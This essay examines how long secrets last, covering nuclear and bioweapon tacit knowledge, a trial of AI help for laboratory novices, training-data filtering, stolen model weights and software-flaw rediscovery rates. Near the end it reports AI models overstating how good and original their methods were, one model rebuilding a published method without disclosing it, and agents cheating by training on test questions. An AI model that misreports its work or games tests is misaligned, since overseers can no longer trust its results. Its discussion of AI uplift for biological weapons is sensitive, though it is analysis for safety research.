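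The experiment ended in April 1967. According to the National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents, the official conclusion was that a government with limited resources could develop a "credible" weapon. The archive also reports that the designers considered their bomb credible without a test but saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing.

This is strong evidence that secrecy was not protecting the basic design. It is much weaker evidence of how soon a country could have a bomb, because the physicists didn't have to produce the nuclear material or make any parts. They also had a good technical library, and when they proposed an experiment, the laboratory's experts calculated the result for them. A real team would have had to do the experiment and might have got it wrong.

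In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that the skill of making nuclear weapons could be lost. They had interviewed American weapons designers, who said that it took years of working alongside experienced colleagues to develop good judgment. MacKenzie and Spinardi also pointed out that information had not spared other countries a great deal of work. The Soviet Union took about four years to test a bomb after Klaus Fuchs described the American design, and Britain took more than five years after deciding to build one, although some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. (A shortage of uranium explains part of the Soviet delay.)

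They argued that if everyone stopped designing and testing nuclear weapons, the people with the skill would eventually die and the world would in a sense have "uninvented" the bomb. Later generations would still know that a bomb was possible and would have many of the documents, but would have to rediscover much of the rest. The Nth Country Experiment is a good objection to this, at least for a crude bomb. The argument is more convincing for the compact, reliable weapons in modern arsenals.

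The United States once lost a skill of this kind. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material used in some American warheads. A plant in Tennessee stopped making it in 1989, and about a decade later the government decided to refurbish the warheads and needed more. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported in 2009 that the government had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. Relearning the process cost tens of millions of dollars and delayed the refurbishment by at least a year.

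Engineers at first reproduced the old process for making Fogbank as well as they could, but the product was not good enough. Los Alamos later explained that an impurity in one of the original raw materials had been essential, and the modern process removed it. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so better records might not have helped. A spy who stole the written process would probably have had even more trouble than the country that invented Fogbank, which had samples, documents and money.

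### Groups that had money and information

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, had plenty of money and several university-trained scientists. In the early 1990s it tried repeatedly to attack people with biological weapons, but no one is confirmed to have died from them. In 1993 its members sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo, but the strain was one that vets use in vaccines and was practically harmless.

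The sect did better with chemistry. It killed eight people with the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, but the factory it built to mass-produce sarin never worked properly. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, and several colleagues later interviewed members of the sect in prison. They concluded that the group had found chemical weapons easier than biological ones, and that hands-on experience mattered in both programmes.

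Governments have had similar trouble. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that the Soviet, Iraqi and other state programmes she studied rarely achieved what their leaders expected, however much they spent. Living organisms are sensitive to handling and behave unpredictably, so a programme depends on experienced teams that stay together. She also found that hiding a programme makes it less likely to succeed, because managers divide up the work and scientists can't freely ask others for help. A determined state can still overcome these obstacles, as the Soviet Union did when it eventually produced large quantities of biological weapons.

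All this makes it harder to judge whether a secret was worth keeping. If nobody outside a small circle has built a weapon, the people inside it may credit secrecy when outsiders lacked the skill or the materials. Shapin quotes Wellerstein's opinion that if the United States gave up all its nuclear secrecy tomorrow, "the world would not measurably become more dangerous". Wellerstein may be overstating this, but the Nth Country Experiment supports him on basic designs.

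The same evidence is less reassuring if skill becomes easier to acquire. A government that unknowingly relied on people's lack of skill might not notice when they gained it. Biologists can now post videos of their techniques, whereas artisans once had to cross borders to pass on their skills. Revill and Jefferson argue that information technology has already weakened the barrier that tacit knowledge poses to biological weapons. An AI model might weaken it further, because a beginner can describe what went wrong and ask what to try next.

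### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. On written biology problems, beginners with access to such models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Neither result shows whether a beginner could do the work in a laboratory.

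Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly divided 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, into two groups. In one group, 77 people could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters turned off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

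The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory but received training only in safety and the general use of AI. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The AI group did somewhat better at one of the three, growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, and did so about six days sooner. They also got further through most of the tasks, even when they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues pooled all the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

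The trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is good evidence against a very large benefit from those models, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

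The study was also easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. The organisers provided the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. But participants could work only during the sessions, whereas a determined person could spend months or years on a real attempt.

The age of the models matters most. Participants started in June 2025 with models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 came out on 7 August, about two weeks before the study ended. All of these models are more than a year old, and the best models of December 2026 are far more capable.

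### Wrong advice or clumsy hands?

Some readers took the trial as proof that tacit knowledge still keeps beginners out. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations and found another explanation for some of the failures. One task began with choosing the right pieces of DNA from a set, which requires a computer but no manual skill. According to the original coding, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right pieces but only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that most failed at the laboratory bench.

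But many of the 56 had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones, and went on to use the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt, so the success rate for the practical part was about 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). The 41% may be slightly too high, because people who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful at the bench. The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and cope better with badly written questions, so a new trial with current models could well find a larger benefit.

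In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) and their colleagues at SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, think that people use "tacit knowledge" for skills of very different difficulty. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one, but learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They argue that it is unwise to rely on beginners' inexperience for protection, because the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic skills.

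The trial partly supports them. More than half the people without AI learned to grow cells in eight weeks, which experts had expected beginners to find hard. But very few people in either group completed all the core tasks, so learning one technique quickly doesn't mean a beginner can soon do everything a project requires. The trial also gives no reason to discount the example of Aum Shinrikyo, whose scientists had far more training than these undergraduates.

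AI models still seem weak at the expert judgment that Jia and colleagues consider the real barrier. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave models the records that real laboratories had at 20 decision points and asked what to do next. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory decided. The models interpreted past experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed, but like the visitors to Collins's laser laboratories, they did not always know which detail to pay attention to. A laboratory's decision is not always the best one, though, so a model could lose marks for a good idea.

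There is some evidence that AI can put tacit knowledge into words. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes an experiment with 456 people who had never tutored mathematics, some of whom received an AI model's account of what expert tutors know. Tutoring is an easier case than laboratory work because it consists mostly of talking. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* covers a September 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that scientists use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory. In the novice trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because they could watch someone do the work.

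### Removing dangerous text from training data

If better advice is what beginners lack, it makes sense to stop models from giving it. Companies usually do this by training a model to refuse, but the knowledge stays in the weights, so someone who has the weights can undo that training. Filtering the training data is meant to avoid this problem. Before training begins, a program removes documents that contain dangerous knowledge, so that the model never learns it.

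O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They searched for documents containing suspicious technical terms, then used a small AI model to select which of these to remove. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without this filtering. The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats and as well as the others on unrelated tests. They still did much worse on those questions after the researchers trained them on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats. Earlier protections had failed after less than a tenth as much training.

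Anthropic published a similar experiment the same month, covering chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Its filter lowered a model's score on a multiple-choice test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, while the model kept its other abilities. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing.

O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so a model that can search the web may look up what it never learned. Their experiments used small models. A frontier model that understands biology very well might work out some of the missing facts, and a filter strict enough to prevent that would remove a lot of useful science. Filtering suits open-weight models best, because their developers can't monitor how people use them and have few other lasting protections.

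### What an AI developer needs besides the method

A company needs chips and experienced staff as well as ideas to build a frontier model. In a work that Hatz reviews, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the key ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind.

How much a rival could do with the ideas depends on how much computing power they require. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives a rare inside view. He writes that better algorithms, which get more ability out of the same number of calculations, have contributed more to recent progress than more computing power has. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that were the most capable in the world at the time, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Outsiders had usually guessed that the training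 took more operations than it did.

10^26 operations is still a great deal of computing. A chip that completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need almost 8,000 years, and 30,000 such chips would need about three months. No small group could afford this, but a large company or a government could.

Better algorithms weaken any limit based on computing power. Suppose researchers cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third every year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.2 × 10^24 after four years, which is close to the threshold above which the treaty Scher and colleagues propose would ban training.

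Kaplan nevertheless calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and most experiments need chips. A rival with many chips can therefore rediscover a secret method. A rival that steals the method may have too few chips to use it.

Staff skill is harder to measure, but Anthropic clearly thinks some of what its staff know is worth hiding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was based on internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. For the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it "could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders can't check this claim, and a company has other reasons to keep its internal affairs private.

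### Why stolen weights are different

Someone who steals a recipe still has to learn how to follow it, but someone who steals a model's weights doesn't have to learn how to train the model, because the weights are the result of the training. They already reflect the staff's failed experiments, good guesses and small adjustments. The thief needs suitable chips and ordinary engineers to run the model, and both are much easier to find than the people who made it.

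An exact copy of a model's weights does everything the original does. British researchers copied a working laser as closely as they could and could not explain why theirs failed, but software can check that every number in a copy of the weights is the same. If Samuel Slater's skill had been in a file, British customs officers would have had to stop every copy, and every American mill could have had one.

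Someone who steals a model's weights does not get everything. A model that is excellent at finding software flaws can use that skill at once on any computer, but a person or a robot must still do the laboratory work to apply a model's knowledge of biology. The weights also don't show how to train a better model, so they lose value as other companies move ahead.

That last limit is getting weaker, because models now do part of the research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the work. A thief with enough chips could use the stolen model to help develop its successor, though he would still lack the company's records and its most experienced people.

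## How often a hidden discovery is found again

A rival who can't steal a secret may still find it independently, as academics did with the public-key encryption that GCHQ had hidden. Individual cases show how this happens but not how often, because people mostly retell the ones that ended memorably. A few researchers have tried to measure how often secrets are rediscovered.

### Discoveries made more than once

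In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. The list included the telephone, the theory of natural selection and calculus, which Europe would have got from Leibniz even if Newton had died young. They argued that an invention becomes more or less inevitable once a society has the knowledge it depends on and a use for it.

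Another sociologist, Robert Merton, went further in 1961, arguing that repeated discovery is the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once need explaining. Many of those would have been repeated if nobody had published them. A scientist who finds his own unfinished result in a journal usually drops the work, so his name never reaches a list like Ogburn and Thomas's. If Merton was right, lists compiled from open science understate how often people would rediscover a secret. Hiding a result removes other scientists' reason to stop looking for it, though it also gives them less to build on.

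Critics usually object that these lists are loose about what counts as the same discovery. The historian Thomas Kuhn studied a dozen contributors to the idea that energy is conserved and found that they had rarely said the same thing. The economist Jacob Schmookler complained that the lists treat a whole class of different machines as one invention. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to prove that a particular invention was inevitable, but it matters less for secrets, because a rival only needs something that does the same job. For example, Schrottenloher's quantum circuits made Google's secrecy pointless even though they were different from Google's.

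The lists also leave out discoveries that only one person made, so they can't show what share of discoveries are repeated. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested a way to estimate that share. He imagined a thousand blindfolded people, each reaching for one of a thousand apples at random. Several people reach for some apples, one person reaches for others, and nobody reaches for the rest. Price compared the result with 264 repeated discoveries that Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber had collected.

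| Independent discoverers | Merton and Barber's count | Expected from the apples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 or more | 17 | 4 |

The match is good except in the last row, presumably because a few ideas are much easier to reach than the rest. In the same model, about 368 apples get exactly one hand, so about 42% of the apples picked get more than one. The 42% is not a measurement, because nobody knows how many discoveries there were to make. But a long list of repeated discoveries proves little by itself, because luck can produce such a list even if most discoveries happen only once.

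### Secret software flaws

Rediscoveries of software flaws are easier to count than rediscoveries of scientific ideas, because programmers can usually tell whether two people have reported the same flaw. Governments also have a practical reason to want to know how often flaws are rediscovered. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw can use it to break into foreign computers or tell the software's maker, who will fix it. If others are likely to find the same flaw soon, keeping it secret leaves the agency's own citizens exposed to attack.

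RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) is based on rare access to the records of a private group that looked for software flaws and wrote programs, called exploits, to take advantage of them. The records covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. In a typical 90-day period, outsiders found and disclosed less than 1% of the flaws the group was holding. They found about 5.7% in a typical year and about 40% over the whole 14 years.

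RAND also estimated how long an exploit lasts before somebody makes the flaw public, using 127 exploits for which it had dates. A quarter lasted no more than about a year and a half, half lasted no more than about five years, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half. The average was 6.9 years.

Those two numbers don't fit together very well. If a flaw had a steady 5.7% chance of discovery each year, its average life would be about 17 years. An average of 6.9 years implies a yearly chance of about 13.5%. The figures differ partly because the 5.7% is a median across calendar years, and because RAND calculated it from a larger group that included flaws whose fate was unknown. The lifetime estimate follows each flaw from its discovery, so it is probably a better guide to how long a secret lasts. It may be somewhat too pessimistic, because it leaves out flaws that programmers removed by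 accident while rewriting their code. Still, secrecy looks safer from the 5.7% alone than from the rest of RAND's data.

Some people in the business thought even 6.9 years was too high an estimate. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes someone from Exodus Intelligence, a company that sells information about such flaws, who put the average closer to one year and the maximum at three.

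Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, examined 2,679 mostly serious flaws in four pieces of software, using public records and some of Google's internal ones. They counted the flaws that at least two separate parties had reported.

| Software | Flaws | Reported again | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (web browser) | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android (phone operating system) | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
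| Firefox (web browser) | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL (encryption software) | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

In both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscovered flaws were found again within a month of the first report.

Herr and colleagues counted a rediscovery whenever any two parties reported the same flaw, including amateurs hunting for rewards. RAND measured how often the public found flaws that a skilled private group already knew about, and that group may have been looking for different flaws in different ways. The public records also include only flaws that someone reported, so easy ones are probably overrepresented there, whereas RAND's records included flaws that were still secret.

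Both studies also miss some rediscoveries. People have little reason to report a flaw again once its maker has published a fix, so Herr and colleagues could observe repeats only in the short time before the fix. The records from that time could also be incomplete. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years until Google and a Finnish company found it within days of each other in 2014. OpenSSL credited only one of them, so this rediscovery is not among the two repeats in the table.

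RAND's data also miss rediscoveries that were kept secret. If American and Chinese spies both knew of the same flaw and told no one, RAND would have counted it as undiscovered. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of government secrecy worry most about adversaries who find a flaw and keep it secret too.

Schmookler's objection applies even here. Herr and colleagues had to publish a revised paper because some of the "duplicates" in Chrome's database came from the same person, or from Google's automatic testing system reporting one flaw twice. Removing them lowered Chrome's rediscovery rate by about three percentage points. The revised paper also drops an estimate that up to a third of the previously unknown flaws that attackers exploit each year might be rediscoveries of the NSA's secret flaws. Nobody outside the agency knows enough about its collection to calculate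 that share.

### A simple model

Suppose a secret has the same chance, *p*, of being rediscovered each year. Its chance of lasting one year is 1 − *p*, and its chance of lasting *t* years is (1 − *p*)^*t*.

| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Still secret after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Half are gone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND's yearly figure) | 94% | 75% | 56% | 12 years |
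| 13.5% (implied by RAND's average life) | 87% | 48% | 23% | 5 years |
| 57% (ten times RAND's yearly figure) | 43% | 1.5% | 0.02% | 10 months |

A low yearly chance of rediscovery gives less protection to someone who has many secrets. By early November 2026, Anthropic had reported about 4,450 flaws in open-source software that, as far as it knew, were still unpatched. Other people would find about 250 of them within a year at a rediscovery rate of 5.7%, and about 2,500 at a rate of 57%.

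Some secrets are clearly harder to find than others, but the model treats them all as equally hard. Suppose half of a government's secrets have a 50% chance of rediscovery each year and the other half have a 2% chance. The average is 26%, and if every secret had that chance each year, only 22% would still be hidden after five years. With the mixed chances, 47% would be, nearly all of them hard ones. The easy secrets tend to be found first, so the rediscovery rate among those left falls over time, and a secret that has lasted ten years is more likely to stay hidden through its eleventh than a new one is through its first. This may partly explain why most of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came so early, although the makers' fixes also cut the counting short.

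The model also assumes that the chance stays the same from year to year. A new tool, a hint in a published paper or an announcement can raise it suddenly, as Google's announcement of its quantum circuits probably did.

Leaks and theft shorten a secret's life further. If *p* is the yearly chance of rediscovery and *q* is the yearly chance of a leak or theft, a secret's chance of lasting a year is (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). With *p* at 5.7% and *q* at 10%, half of all secrets are lost within about four years instead of twelve. Leaks can easily become the main danger when many people know the secret. If each of 100 people independently has a 1% chance of giving it away each year, it has only a 37% chance of lasting the year.

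Theft can also release many secrets at once. In 2016 and 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, and criminals used one of the flaws to spread the damaging WannaCry worm. Herr and colleagues note that someone else had already found and fixed only one of five serious flaws in one of these leaks, though they warn against reading much into such a small sample. The other four became public through theft before they had through rediscovery.

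### Patents under secrecy orders

If rediscovery were nearly inevitable, forcing inventors to keep quiet would make little difference to what other people invented. The US Patent Office's secrecy orders during the Second World War provide a large test of this. The office issued them on about 11,000 patent applications, many in radar, electronics and synthetic materials. An inventor who received an order could not disclose the invention or apply for a patent abroad, and the office stopped processing the application. The government lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended.

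In *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), the economist Daniel Gross compared these inventions with others from the same period and fields that had not received secrecy orders. He found that secrecy reduced the number of later inventions that built on the hidden ones and made it harder for owners to turn the hidden inventions into products. In later work, he found that affected companies moved their patenting into other fields and the change lasted until at least 1960. The orders also seem to have kept the technology out of public view fairly well.

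These results are evidence against the strongest claims that rediscovery is inevitable. Other inventors did not simply fill the gap, even after the orders ended. But officials presumably chose to restrict inventions of unusual military value, whose later history might have differed even without the orders. Gross also relied largely on patent citations, which are good for showing who built on an invention but can miss people who found the same thing independently and never patented it. The results also don't show that the orders kept anything from Germany, which had its own radar engineers and chemists.

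The orders had a drawback, because most of the people they kept in ignorance were other American inventors, who were on the same side in the war.

### What AI changes

There seems to be no public count from 2026 to compare with those of 2017. But the older studies help explain why AI should raise the rate of rediscovery. RAND suggested that private and public researchers rarely found the same flaws partly because they used different techniques. It also warned that even deeply buried flaws could turn up twice if everyone searched the same way. Many people now search with the same few models.

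AI also makes searches more thorough. If a program has 1,000 flaws, all equally easy to find, a rival who finds 50 of them has a 5% chance of having found any particular one. If an AI model helps him find 500, the chance is 50%. The program's maker can also use the same model to find and fix flaws, and any flaw the maker finds is no longer secret.

That two companies separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography fits this pattern, but a single case doesn't give us a rate.

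The methods companies use to train AI are a different case. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an October 2026 test by Epoch AI of whether models could rediscover one. Human researchers had recently published a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI chose two models whose training had finished too early to cover it, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It gave each one 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and asked it to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. The models had no internet access, and they had to come up with the ideas, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results themselves.

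Neither model came close to matching the human researchers' improvement. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of it. But its method slowed down training, and after correcting for that and for gains outside the rules, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%. Even this seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely, and then wrote reports that overstated how good and original their methods were.

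Newer models had probably been trained on the human researchers' paper, but still did not fully match it. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the published method without disclosing this. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but stopped after several disappointing experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that having an idea and carrying it out are both bottlenecks, much as Collins found with lasers.

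The newer models' results also show an advantage of not publishing a method. Later models are likely to learn a published method without anybody trying to teach them, but a method that stays inside a company doesn't spread this way.

*ImportAI 449* (2026) describes an earlier test with similar results. In March, AI agents were given partly trained models and tried to finish training them. The best agent raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%, while staff at the companies that built the models had reached 51.1%. But an agent from September 2025 had scored only 9.9%, so the gap was closing quickly. Some agents cheated, for instance by training on the test questions.

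The Epoch AI result is good evidence that a rival could not yet rediscover an unpublished training method just by asking a publicly available model. It is weaker evidence that such a method is safe from rivals, because it covers only one technique, and a real competitor would have skilled researchers directing the models and far more computing power. DeepSeek's researchers worked out much of the method behind o1 within months. The strongest models inside AI companies may also do better than the ones Epoch AI tested.

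AI will probably speed up the rediscovery of some secrets much more than others. A model that thinks it has found a software flaw can often check by running the program, and a computer can check every step of a formal proof. A new training method takes hours or days to test, and a useless one can look good by luck. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* adds that agents still lack creativity and judgment in this kind of work, although better training may change that. For now, we should expect hidden flaws and mathematical weaknesses to be found again sooner than hidden training methods, if nobody leaks them.

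### The secrets nobody counts

Historians can study only the secrets that came out, which makes secrets look shorter-lived than they are. Suppose secrets have a 5.7% chance of coming out each year, so that they last 17 years on average. Ten years after a group of these secrets began, a historian would know of only 44% of them, and those would have lasted an average of four and a half years.

RAND could largely avoid this mistake because it had a list of flaws that were still secret. It used a method from medical research, where some patients are still alive when a study ends. Researchers don't know when those patients will die, but their calculation includes the fact that each survived at least until then. A historian of state secrets has no such list. The NSA may have mathematical discoveries from the 1970s that nobody has matched, and if so, no table of rediscoveries includes them.

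Fame also distorts the record, because leaks and successful rediscoveries are easier to remember than kept secrets and failed attempts. People remember Klaus Fuchs because he gave away atomic bomb secrets, and they have no such reason to remember a colleague who kept quiet. DeepSeek became famous for matching o1, but few people could name a company that tried and gave up.

Some of the bias is in the opposite direction. When two governments find the same thing and both hide it, outsiders see no sign that it was found twice. A thief who steals a method may never be caught, and a company that discovers a theft may prefer not to mention it. The known cases therefore exaggerate how quickly secrets come out but also miss some secrets that others have already found or stolen, and there is no reason to think the two errors cancel.

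Anthropic's ledger of hashes could produce better figures for software flaws. Most flaws enter it before anyone knows whether they will stay secret, so the list includes both flaws that do and flaws that don't. If Anthropic recorded every case in which someone else reported the same flaw first, a researcher could measure how often people rediscover flaws now that they search with AI. The count would still leave out attackers who find a flaw and tell nobody.
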